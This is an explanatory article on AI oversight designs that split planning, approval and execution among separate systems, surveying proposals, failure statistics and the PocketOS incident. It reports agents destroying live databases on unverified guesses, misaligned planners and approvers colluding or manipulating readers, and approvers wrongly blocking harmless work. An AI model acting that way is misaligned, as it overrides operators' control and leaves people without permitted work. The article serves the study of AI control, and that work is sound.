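# AI oversight designs that use separate models to propose, approve and execute plans, and what they cost

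## What is a design in which one AI proposes, another approves and a third acts?

A three-role design divides work among AI systems so that no single one can take a consequential action by itself. The planner drafts a plan or proposes an action, the approver allows or rejects it before anything runs, and the executor carries out only what the approver has allowed. The idea comes from accounting and public administration, which had rules about who may sign, pay and record long before computers existed.

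Researchers propose such designs mainly for AI agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) connected to other software so that it can act. The model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, to do something such as delete a file or send a payment, and the surrounding software carries it out. Jing (2026) points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that a reader can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, while an agent that gets an action wrong has already acted.

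An AI agent may take a wrong action because it makes a mistake, because an outsider has planted instructions in a document it reads, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people it serves intend. Misalignment is the hardest of these to rule out, because developers cannot yet inspect a model and confirm that it is free of it. Developers who use a three-role design therefore assume that any one system might be misaligned, and try to limit the harm that system could do alone.

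### Moving a database with three systems

Suppose a company asks AI to move its 200,000 customer records to a new database. The planner writes four steps: create the new database, copy the records into it, point the website at the new copy, and delete the old copy.

The approver allows the first two steps because neither destroys anything. It also allows the website switch, which could go wrong but can be reversed while the old copy exists. It holds back the deletion until somebody has verified the new copy. The executor runs the three approved steps and then, at the approver's request, compares the two databases record by record. It finds that 600 old records have no match in the new database, which rejected their date format. The planner proposes a repair, the approver allows it, the executor runs it, and a second comparison finds no mismatches. Only then does the approver allow the deletion.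 Because the approver relies on the executor's comparison, it never has to trust the planner about whether the copying went well.

This design works only if each system is technically unable to exceed its limits. Instructing the planner to leave the databases alone is not enough if it has the password. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a strict version in which the planner runs in a sealed process with no access to files, the network or the command line, and can only send proposals down one channel. The executor has full access to the machine, but it contains no language model and no record of the conversation, so nobody can persuade it to take an action. The approver judges each proposed action without seeing the planner's conversation, and the planner can neither read nor change the approver's rules. The drawback of this isolation is that the approver may lack relevant context, such as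 the customer's request to delete the old copy.

In Fokou's implementation, the approver and the executor share one process, which Fokou treats as trusted. Only the planner is isolated from the rest of the system, so a fault in the trusted process could break both the check and the action. The executor is ordinary software rather than an AI model, as it is in Jing's design. Whether the executor needs to be a model depends on how fully the approved step is specified. A complete command leaves it nothing to decide, but an instruction such as "Copy the records" requires it to make many decisions that the approver has not checked.

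An approval also has to specify exactly what it permits. Jing uses what can be called a bound approval, which permits one exact action, once. The approver records a digital fingerprint of the file to be run. The executor recomputes the fingerprint just before running the file, refuses if the two differ, and marks the approval as used. In the database example, permission to delete the old copy would not cover deleting the new one or a second deletion next month. Jing added both limits after tests showed that earlier versions could run actions nobody had approved.

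### The same job with one agent

A single agent given the same job might write the same four steps, but it would also run them and decide alone whether the copy was good enough to delete the original. If it wrongly believed that all 200,000 records had arrived, it would pass its own check and delete the original.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login credential mismatch during a routine task. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, because it assumed the volume belonged only to the test environment. The volume held the live database and the recent backups, and one tool call deleted all of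 it in nine seconds. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), no human had approved the step, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS staff had to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed and had not verified. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the pattern of a single system both forming a belief and having the power to act on it.

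Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, and the agent's token gave it access well beyond the test environment. A fixed rule requiring confirmation before any volume is deleted would probably have been enough, without a second AI. An AI approver might have made the same guess about the volume as the agent and approved the deletion. The case is therefore good evidence for separating the decision from the action, but much weaker evidence for making the separate decider an AI.

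The same kind of failure occurred with a newer model three months later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

A simpler remedy would be to keep the single agent and instruct it to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave three models from different developers this instruction and tested each on 150 cases, five times over. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, but this figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that nobody but the agent would be there to answer it. The result would look better with an attentive person at the keyboard. Even then, the models' inconsistency would make them a poor safeguard for steps that nobody can undo. Given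 an identical case five times, with the setting for randomness at zero, they gave the same answer every time in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

### Separation of duties among people

Organisations have long handled this problem among human staff through separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every stage of a sensitive task. In the standard example, one clerk enters an invoice, a manager approves it, and someone else releases the money. A clerk who invents a supplier then can't get it paid unless the manager approves the fake invoice.

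*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, calls for separating authority (the power to approve), custody (control of the money or goods) and accounting (keeping the record). These duties correspond fairly well to the approver, executor and log. According to the rulebook, separation lowers the risk of abuse but "cannot absolutely prevent" it, since two or more employees can act together. The equivalent among AI systems is collusion, in which they cooperate to defeat the check that one was meant to place on the other.

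Imperial China divided its government in a similar way. Under the Three Departments system, which took shape under the Sui dynasty (581–618), the Secretariat drafted policy, the Chancellery reviewed it and the Department of State Affairs carried it out. Jing named his design after this system but claimed only organisational inspiration. The later history is a little discouraging, because by the ninth century the Chancellery had lost most of its reviewing work and looked after seals and ceremonies. The Song dynasty eventually merged it with the Secretariat, whose drafts it had once reviewed.

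GAO lets managers use other safeguards when they have too few staff to divide the work. A company using AI rarely has this problem, because it can start another copy of a model. But unlike two clerks, who are different people, two copies of a model share whatever flaws it has.

### Where the designs differ

This is why it matters whether a design uses three different models or one model in three roles. Drexler notes that his open agency model, an early version of the idea, describes roles and not the systems that fill them, so one large model could in principle fill them all. Three copies of one model with separate permissions still give some protection. Answers vary considerably from run to run, so one copy may make a mistake that another does not. The protection is weaker against a flaw in the model itself, which all three copies share. If the model takes equal record counts as proof that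 data was transferred correctly, a planner and an approver built on it would both accept 200,000 records whose addresses had been scrambled on the way.

Designs also differ in whether the approver reads the whole plan or one action at a time. An approver that reads the whole plan can notice a missing step, such as verifying the copy before the deletion. One that reads single actions sees only a request to delete a database, and has to learn from somewhere else whether the copy is sound. But a plan can't include everything that happens once work begins. When the planner wrote its four steps, nobody knew that 600 records would fail to copy. Jing and Fokou both check single actions, and in Fokou's design an earlier approval doesn't carry over to the next action. Since harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, Fokou also labels sensitive data, and the labels follow the data from one step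 to the next.

The approver can be a set of rules, an AI model or a person. Jing's approver is a set of 17 fixed rules with three possible verdicts: allow, deny, or ask a person, whose silence counts as a refusal. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they only cover what somebody thought to write down. A rule can forbid deleting any live database that lacks a matching copy, but it can't judge whether 600 missing records are abandoned test accounts or paying customers. An AI model can attempt that judgement, and some coding products now use one as the approver. A person can also find out whether the law obliges the company to keep the old copy, but people are slow and tire of being asked.

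Fokou combines all of these in sequence. Fixed rules settle most actions. Pattern-matching software and a small trained classifier examine the rest, and either can block an action. A separate language model, different from the planner's, reviews the unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default. Any that remain go to a person, and the system refuses the action if the person doesn't answer within five minutes. An error at any stage also blocks the action.

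Some designs add an auditor, which reviews the record after the event. GAO makes the same distinction between preventive controls, which act before something goes wrong, and detective controls, which find it afterwards, and advises managers to consider preventive ones first. Discovering a wrongful deletion the next morning is of limited use unless a copy survives, so Fokou's executor saves the state of anything it is about to delete or overwrite. That works inside the company's own systems but can't undo an email already sent. The auditor should also be separate from the approver. Under a rule for computer systems from the US standards institute NIST, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit.

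### Two ways for an approver to be wrong

An approver's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-denial rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. For example, three approvers might each judge the same 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless.

| Approver | Harmful actions let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-denial rate |
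|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 of 20 | 0% | 980 of 980 | 100% |
| Allows everything | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 980 | 0% |
| Judges each action | 2 of 20 | 10% | 49 of 980 | 5% |

The approver that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, but the company's database move would never begin, and the company would soon switch the approver off. A low miss rate therefore means little without the false-denial rate. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The approver that allows everything is right 980 times in 1,000, while the one that judges each action is right only 949 times, although it stops 18 of the 20 harmful actions. Most of its refusals are still wrong, since 49 of the 67 actions it blocks are harmless.

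Jing reports both rates for his own design. The full system, which adds an operating-system barrier around the executor, blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. The system let through 23.0% of openly dangerous operations, again counting every referral to a person as an approval. The approver made none of the six wrongful refusals. Its rules allowed work in a temporary folder that the barrier blocked, so some tasks were approved and then failed when the executor tried to run them.

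## Who proposed dividing the work, and does it remove the danger?

The idea of making untrusted AI systems check one another is decades older than the designs Jing and Fokou published in 2026. Eric Drexler, an engineer and AI researcher at Oxford, recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler has since proposed several versions. Other writers have kept the basic division but changed who approves the plans.

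### Drexler's versions

Early writing about AI risk mostly imagined one superintelligent agent, far more capable than any person, that both makes plans and acts on them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could get the same abilities from many separate AI services, each with a limited job.

Drexler's clearest example is his reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and warned that the instruction wouldn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody has to hand over cancer research as a single job. Some AI systems would propose experiments, others would run them in particular laboratories, and others would describe how each proposal would affect people. Humans would still make the decisions that law and research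 ethics already require of them, such as whether to try a drug on patients.

Drexler expected the AI critics to rely partly on software that learns from news, novels, court records and similar material to predict what people approve of. He acknowledged that such software can object to a consequence that the plan predicts, like a kidnapping, but may miss one that nobody predicted. He also thought that approval might be fairly easy to define for a self-driving car but intractable for a plan with broad effects on human affairs.

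Drexler's open agency model of 2023 applies the same division to language models. Several models write competing plans, critics help to compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler intends it for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and he sees no problem with a single agent that drives a car or plays a board game.

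Drexler expects dividing the work to improve safety in several ways. The planner receives its goal as an instruction for one job, so it needs no lasting goal of its own to defend. The plan is written down outside the model, where others can read it, and a poor explanation is a good reason to reject it. Because the work proceeds in small steps, one bad proposal should do limited damage. Drexler developed this last point in his work on "role architectures", which assumes that language models usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

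The 2025 version is the most explicit that people choose the plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Drexler concludes that safety doesn't require building a superintelligent entity and guaranteeing its good behaviour. Such a guarantee wouldn't be enough anyway, since careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous. He still calls further progress on alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful.

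A person makes the main choice in Drexler's design, whereas in Fokou's a person sees only the few actions that the automatic checks couldn't settle. A company that wants its agents to work overnight will prefer Fokou's design, but it will then depend much more on the quality of the AI approver.

### Other candidates for the approver

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, described "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). His approvers are AI systems that criticise each other's plans and audit each other's behaviour at random. He relies on giving them different incentives. For example, developers might train the planner to produce answers that people rate highly. They might train the auditor to find convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading, so that it gains nothing by agreeing with the planner.

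David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposed replacing most of the approver's judgement with mathematics. In his open agency architecture, people and AI systems first build a model of the relevant part of the world, one that people can understand the way they understand existing science. People then state formally which outcomes are unacceptable. A powerful AI searches for a plan, and software checks whether the plan avoids those outcomes in the model.

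This depends on two assumptions that nobody has established. The first is that the model can be accurate enough to be useful while remaining understandable. The second is that a list of conditions people can follow is enough to rule out catastrophe. Dalrymple expects that if either assumption is false, people will find out before they run anything, so the attempt would fail harmlessly. He has since replaced the draft with a research programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency.

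Seth Herd made a much less demanding suggestion in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023). Whenever an agent produces a plan, the surrounding software starts a fresh copy of the language model, which hasn't seen the discussion behind the plan. The software prompts this copy to describe how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the software averages their answers. If the risk is too high, the agent revises the plan or refers it to a person.

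Herd argues that a copy that set out to do harm would have to outsmart all the others. But language models have blind spots, and he judges the review too unreliable on its own to justify letting an agent run unsupervised. He presents it as one layer among several, and expects developers to feel pressure to weaken any review that uses too many resources or rejects too many plans.

Fokou makes a more pessimistic assumption than Herd, that an attacker may already control the planner completely. He relies on the planner's isolation to ensure that every harmful action has to go through the approver. The proposals differ most in who or what the approver is.

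| Proposal | Who plans | Who approves | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2025 version | Competing AI models | People, with advice from competing AI critics | Specialised AI agents |
| Karnofsky | An AI system | AI critics and auditors, with people judging disputes | Not specified |
| Dalrymple | A powerful AI search | Software that checks the plan against formal conditions set by people | An AI system that follows the checked plan |
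| Herd | A language model agent | Fresh copies of a language model, then a person if the risk is high | The same agent |
| Fokou | An isolated language model | Rules, a classifier, a separate model, then a person | Ordinary software |

### Soares's dilemma

In July 2022, Soares reviewed a series of AI safety plans through imaginary dialogues. In one, "Imaginary Eric", a stand-in for Drexler, proposes splitting AI into separate services, none of which would be dangerous alone. Soares warned that his imaginary opponents might misrepresent the real people, so Drexler's own view may differ. Soares answers that the plan fails because either the services are too limited to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem.

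In the cancer example, a system that only summarises medical papers is unlikely to be dangerous, but also unlikely to find a cure. A system that can invent one has to understand biology, laboratories, institutions and long chains of cause and effect, and a misaligned system could use that understanding for other purposes. Soares also expects that AI abilities will at some point extend suddenly into many new areas, but that the good behaviour developers trained into the system will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". A service that seemed limited when developers deployed it might therefore gain wider abilities later.

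Drexler rejects the idea that the services must be weak, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Current practice supports this, since the planners that Jing and Fokou worked with are general-purpose language models. But a planner that capable is also the kind of system Soares means when he says that one part will hold the whole problem.

Drexler argues that the rest of the organisation can contain such a planner. He accepts that any component might be deceptive, as long as the critics don't cooperate with the planner, and he lists conditions that he thinks would make such cooperation fail. If he is right, developers can use the planner without first aligning it, but they still need approvers that can recognise a bad plan from a very capable source.

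Dalrymple accepted more of the objection. He agreed that the part of his architecture that searches for plans would hold the general intelligence, and he relied on the formal check to keep it on target. He also didn't mind the charge that his design avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He saw the design as a temporary measure for a world with little time. A critic replied that the central problem is the less ambitious one of building a system that gains new understanding and completes some impressive real-world task without killing anyone. By that definition, the problem still applies to Dalrymple's planner, and the formal check has to solve it.

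Soares also worried that while careful people work with divided systems, someone else will build an undivided one and cause the disaster first. The design would then not be enough to protect the world, but that wouldn't make it useless to those who adopt it.

The dilemma shows where the danger would be, but dividing the work still has some benefit, because a misaligned planner without passwords or network access can do less than one that has them.

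### A dangerous plan in someone else's hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, raised a deeper objection in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Ngo asked about an AI that makes better plans than any human being but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked why this would be any safer. Suppose the AI designs a microscopic machine and expresses the design as a DNA sequence. A laboratory would make the same thing whether the AI sent it the sequence directly or a person read the sequence and retyped it into an email.

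Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the search that produced the plan. A planner searches many possible plans and keeps the ones that lead to the goal. Some of those also do terrible harm, and nothing makes the planner discard them unless its goal rules out that harm. One speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, though people look for it in the AI that decides and acts.

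Ngo suggested that a planner might work only on hypothetical situations, describing what would achieve a goal in an imagined world without trying to steer the real one. Yudkowsky granted that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, if it could be built. He still thought it dangerous, because anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical case and then carry out the plan it gave.

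Ngo also asked whether developers could have the planner give only a short outline, which would leave less room for hidden manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that the plan's length matters less than how hard the plan was to find. An outline that took little thought is safe, but people could have written it themselves. If finding the outline took a superhuman understanding of the world, people have to trust that understanding.

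The two agreed that not every useful plan requires a dangerous search, since AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being able to take over the world. This limits the objection, but they disagree about which tasks do require such a search. Yudkowsky's argument is weak for the database move described earlier, because the dangerous step is a deletion that any competent approver can see. It is much stronger for a plan to release a new organism, because nobody can trace the organism's effects by reading the plan.

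Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the person who reads the plan. If people carry out any plan they find convincing, they are part of the system that executes it, and a model can act on the world by writing a convincing plan.

People can refuse to run a dangerous plan, but this protects them only if they notice the danger. Someone who asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and sees that the first step is to manipulate the reader, can stop reading and never run it. The developers will probably then train the planner not to produce manipulative plans, but they can only penalise the manipulation they notice, so the training may favour plans whose manipulation is harder to spot. Rewarding plans only for effectiveness is no better, because it favours ruthless ones.

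Drexler considered this problem in 2019. He argued that developers can optimise advice for the results it would bring if the client acted on it, rather than for the client's acceptance, so that the planner is not rewarded for manipulating the client's decision. This is a good answer in principle, and it means that the approver's verdicts should stay out of the planner's training. He conceded that competition may still favour AI systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that sells planning software has a strong incentive to train it on which plans customers accept.

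Keeping the verdicts out of training doesn't remove the problem entirely, because choosing the best-looking of many plans has a similar effect. Suppose the planner writes 100 plans for moving the database. 98 of them compare every field of every record, which takes six hours. The other two compare only the number of records, which takes one hour. An approver that doesn't account for the possibility that the counts match while the addresses are scrambled will pick one of the two fast plans. The plan that runs then has a flaw found in only 2% of the plans, without anyone intending it. Drexler's model, which produces many plans and discards most of them, is exposed to this unless at least one critic can detect the flaw.

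All of this can happen while the technical barrier between planner and executor works as designed. The barrier stops the planner from acting through the software, but the planner can still persuade someone who trusts what it writes to act for it. Fokou acknowledges that his design doesn't cover an agent that talks its user into taking a harmful action by hand.

### When the planner is more capable than the approver

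Most of these arguments depend on whether the approver can understand what it is approving. Karnofsky explains the difficulty with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to help choose. Some applicants are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some want to steal the money.

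In the analogy of a child who relies on adults to run a company, AI checks and balances would mean asking one adult to watch another. Adult A might report that adult B is deceiving the child, and B might deny it. Karnofsky calls it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out who is right, and thinks it depends on the details. The child can check a claim that B has sold the company's headquarters by going to see who is in the building. But if A and B disagree about whether an accounting method hides a loss, the child may believe the more confident speaker.

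The usual reply is that checking a plan can be much easier than making one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Likewise, the comparison that exposed the 600 missing records didn't require understanding how the planner designed the move. Dalrymple builds on this asymmetry. He wants to use search programs in which guesses affect only how quickly the program finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A capable but untrustworthy AI could then supply the guesses, because bad ones would only slow the search.

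This works as far as people can say what they want to check. Comparing the databases shows that every record arrived, but not that the planner's steps left no extra copy of the customer data somewhere else. Somebody would have to think of a second test for that. Nobody could write down all the tests for a plan to change a country's tax system, so the approver would have to predict the consequences itself. That may take nearly as much ability as writing the plan. Formal conditions have a similar problem, because people already struggle to judge formal statements only a few hundred lines long.

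Another response is to make the approver as capable as the planner. Drexler recommended in 2019 that developers apply comparable AI abilities to supervision, and Herd does so by using copies of a language model for both jobs. The copies are equally capable, but they share the same flaws. Improvements to the model also strengthen both the planner and the approver. Herd cites Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores and scores several lines of reasoning. It raised the share of number puzzles that GPT-4 could solve from 4% to 74%. An approver could use this method to find flaws in a plan, but a planner could use it to write plans whose flaws are harder to find.

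If the approver is an AI as capable as the planner, people in charge who can't follow the planner's reasoning may not be able to follow the approver's either. They then have to take its verdict on trust, which brings back the original problem of knowing whether an AI is misaligned.

Karnofsky's best suggestion here is to use specialised critics. Developers would reward each critic only for exposing flaws, and make it compete with others looking for the same ones. A critic that kept quiet about a flaw would lose the reward, and a rival might report the flaw anyway. People wouldn't have to follow the whole argument as long as one critic could point to something they can verify. This seems more promising for a security hole, which an engineer can confirm by testing, than for a claim that a policy will go badly in twenty years.

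There is little evidence on how much such help achieves. Karnofsky points to an early experiment in which an AI learned to criticise its own answers, and its criticisms helped people rate those answers more accurately. The result is encouraging, but the experiment used an AI from 2022 or earlier and answers that people could still judge. He also worries that checks and balances might work well at first and then fail without warning as the systems become more capable.

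Fokou's tests are more recent and concern actions. The language model in his approver was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Planners built on Haiku, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, so those runs couldn't show how well the approver worked. Fokou therefore sent 280 harmful actions straight to the approver, as if an attacker had taken over the planner. The approver blocked 277 of them and none of 50 harmless actions, but with so few harmless cases, the true false-denial rate could be as high as about 7%. A stricter setting blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones. Most of these wrong denials came from the classifier, which had learned to recognise suspicious text rather than harmful actions.

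These are good results for a fixed list of attacks. But no planner studied the approver and designed an action to get past it, so the results don't measure how well the approver handles a planner more capable than itself. A fairer test of Karnofsky's worry would keep the approver the same and give it plans from increasingly capable planners, to see whether its miss rate rises.

The three attacks that got through also suggest that an approver can lack information, not just ability. All three were ambiguous actions that the language model had to judge without seeing the planner's conversation, which Fokou's design withholds from it. A more capable approver might have guessed better, but it would still have had to guess the action's purpose.

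## When would several models have to fail together for harm to occur?

The main argument for a three-role design is that harm takes more than one failure. An approver that has to guess an action's purpose will sometimes guess wrong, but a wrong guess does no damage if the planner proposed nothing harmful. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the same argument for computer security in general. A lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so that no single accident or betrayal is enough to open it.

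Whether a planner, an approver and an executor would all have to be misaligned at once for harm to occur depends mostly on what the executor can do. The claim that they would is the strongest version of an argument in a forum post, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, which argues that AI systems that audit one another needn't each be aligned, as long as their failures aren't perfectly correlated.

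### Eight combinations

The planner, approver and executor can each be aligned or misaligned, which gives eight combinations. Suppose that a misaligned planner proposes harmful plans, a misaligned approver allows them, and a misaligned executor does harm whenever it can. Suppose also, optimistically, that an aligned approver recognises every harmful plan.

| Planner | Approver | Executor | Harm if the executor can go beyond the approved plan? | Harm if it can do only what the approver allowed? | Harm if, in addition, a sound executor refuses harmful plans? |
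|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sound | No | No | No |
| Misaligned | Sound | Sound | No | No | No |
| Sound | Misaligned | Sound | No | No | No |
| Sound | Sound | Misaligned | Yes | No | No |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | Sound | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misaligned | Sound | Misaligned | Yes | No | No |
| Sound | Misaligned | Misaligned | Yes | No | No |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
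| **Harmful combinations** | | | **5** | **2** | **1** |

An executor that can go beyond the plan can do harm alone. For example, a company might give the executor the database password and send it the approved plan as written instructions. The approver has checked the instructions, but nothing stops the executor from doing something else. Harm is possible in all four combinations where the executor is misaligned, and in a fifth where the proposer and approver are both misaligned and a sound executor runs the harmful plan they produced and approved.

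If the executor can do only what the approver allowed, it can't cause harm on its own, so harm requires the planner and the approver to fail together. For harm to require all three to fail, an aligned executor must also be willing to refuse a harmful plan. That willingness isn't enough without the limit on what the executor can do, because a misaligned executor could still cause harm alone.

A simple example shows how much it matters to confine the executor to the plan. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. The chance of a harmful combination is 10.9% if the executor can go beyond the plan, 1% if it can't, and 0.1% if it also refuses harmful plans. A single agent would have a 10% chance of being misaligned, so dividing the work without confining the executor is slightly riskier than not dividing it.

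The table covers only harmful actions. A misaligned approver or executor can also do harm by stopping at a bad moment, and confinement doesn't prevent this. For example, it could stop after the website has been disconnected from the old database but before it has been connected to the new one.

### Bound approvals

A bound approval, which permits one exact action once, reduces the five harmful combinations to two. The details are easy to get wrong. In Jing's first version, the approval's fingerprint covered only the description of the action, so the file that carried it out could change after the approver had allowed it. In two of seven tests, the changed file deleted a decoy file. Once Jing tied the approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven changed files ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval until he made each approval expire on first use.

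If an AI executor might be misaligned, a separate program has to compare the fingerprints and hold the passwords. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) puts such a program between an agent and its tools. Suppose a reviewer approves sending a particular summary of a report to a particular address. If the agent edits the summary, the approval no longer applies. The agent needs a new approval even if it generates an identical summary again, and a failed attempt also uses up the approval.

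Shivakumar and colleagues proved that every protected action that runs matches an approval issued earlier in the same task, and that no approval covers two actions. The proof assumes that every such action passes through the checking program, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. It does not establish that the approver's judgement is sound. A bound approval guarantees that the executor does what the approver allowed, so if the approver allows a harmful plan, the executor will run it.

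Ensuring that an approved action happens only once is also harder than it sounds. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests it again. A system that records only which approval tokens have been used may issue a new token for the same permission, allowing a second $500 transfer even though no system involved is misaligned. Across 10,152 test runs in which agents couldn't tell whether an action had worked, they often repeated it. Xu, Fan and colleagues propose a permanent record of what the user authorised and how much of it remains unused. The bank must also recognise a repeated request by its reference number, because otherwise a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second payment.

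An approval can also go out of date. In the database example, the approver allows the deletion because a comparison found no mismatches. If a customer then changes an address in the old copy, the deletion is no longer safe, even though the command hasn't changed. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes an approval that also carries a fingerprint of the relevant data and becomes void if the data changes.

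Separating the models doesn't help much if the approved step is as vague as "copy the records". A misaligned executor could do harm through the choices left to it, so safety still partly depends on the executor being aligned.

### What a refusing executor adds

The executor in Fokou's design contains no language model, so it can't reject a plan for being harmful. Harm therefore requires only two failures, the planner's and the approver's. Fokou treats the planner as already compromised, so the approver has to be right every time.

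A developer could use an AI model as the executor and ask it to refuse harmful plans. If bound approvals confine the model, this only lets it refuse, so it acts as a second approver. A second approver helps to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. A second approver also wrongly refuses some harmless actions. If each approver blocks 5% of them, the two together could block up to 10%.

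### How likely is a joint failure?

The number of systems that must fail is a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how often they fail on the same task. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they will all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

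For two systems, a standard formula covers everything in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for two models that judge the same claims, and it applies equally to a planner and an approver:

**joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

- p₁ is the share of tasks on which the planner proposes something harmful.
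- p₂ is the share of tasks on which the approver would let a harmful plan through if it received one.
- r is the error correlation, which is 0 if the two fail independently and rises as their failures fall on the same tasks.

The term p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate if the systems fail independently. The rest is the covariance, the extra overlap between their failures. It equals r times the product of the two systems' standard deviations, where a system that fails with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

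Two systems also can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the joint failure rate is at most min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose the planner proposes a harmful plan in 1% of tasks and the approver errs in 10%. In 100,000 tasks, the planner produces 1,000 harmful plans. The table shows how many of them run.

| Error correlation (r) | Joint failure rate | Harmful plans that run, of 1,000 |
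|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.05 | about 0.25% | about 250 |
| 0.1 | about 0.4% | about 400 |
| 0.2 | about 0.7% | about 700 |
| 0.3 | about 1% | about 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the planner's and approver's errors makes harm four times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. At about 0.3, the approver misses nearly every harmful plan the planner proposes, even though its error rate over all tasks is still 10%. A developer who tests the approver on a varied set of harmful plans could therefore correctly measure a miss rate of 10% and then find that it misses almost all of this planner's harmful plans.

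The benefit disappears at such a low correlation because the two error rates differ. A correlation of 1 would require both systems to fail on exactly the same tasks, which is impossible when the approver fails on 10,000 tasks and the planner on only 1,000. Even if all 1,000 of the planner's failures are among the approver's 10,000, the approver fails on another 9,000 tasks, which limits the correlation to 0.30. If both systems failed on 10% of tasks, the same correlation of 0.3 would give a joint failure rate of 3.7%, and the approver would still stop 63% of the harmful plans.

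As the planner improves, it takes even less correlation between the two models' failures to make the approver useless. If the planner proposes harm in only 0.1% of tasks, a correlation of about 0.095 is enough to make an approver with a 10% failure rate useless. Harm is still rare because the planner rarely proposes it, but the approver prevents none of it.

A correlation measured on one pair of systems therefore can't go straight into the formula for another pair with different error rates. Gorbett and colleagues deal with this by dividing r by the maximum that the two error rates allow. In their tests, pairs of models averaged between about a third and a half of that maximum. If a planner and an approver overlapped to the same degree, between 400 and 550 of the 1,000 harmful plans would run. This is only an illustration, because the tested models judged whether claims were true and had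 error rates far above 1%.

Lowering the correlation doesn't help if accuracy falls too much. Suppose the company replaces its approver with a less similar model. This halves the correlation from 0.1 to 0.05, but the new approver errs in 20% of tasks instead of 10%. The joint failure rate is still about 0.4%.

### Three routes to joint failure

A planner and an approver can fail together because they make the same honest mistake, have learned the same unintended aim, or are cooperating. These causes need different remedies, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

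Models most commonly fail together by making the same honest mistake. For example, both might believe that equal record counts prove a copy succeeded. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software development. If one model writes, defends and tests a program, it introduces flaws that it then misses when defending the program and never looks for when testing it.

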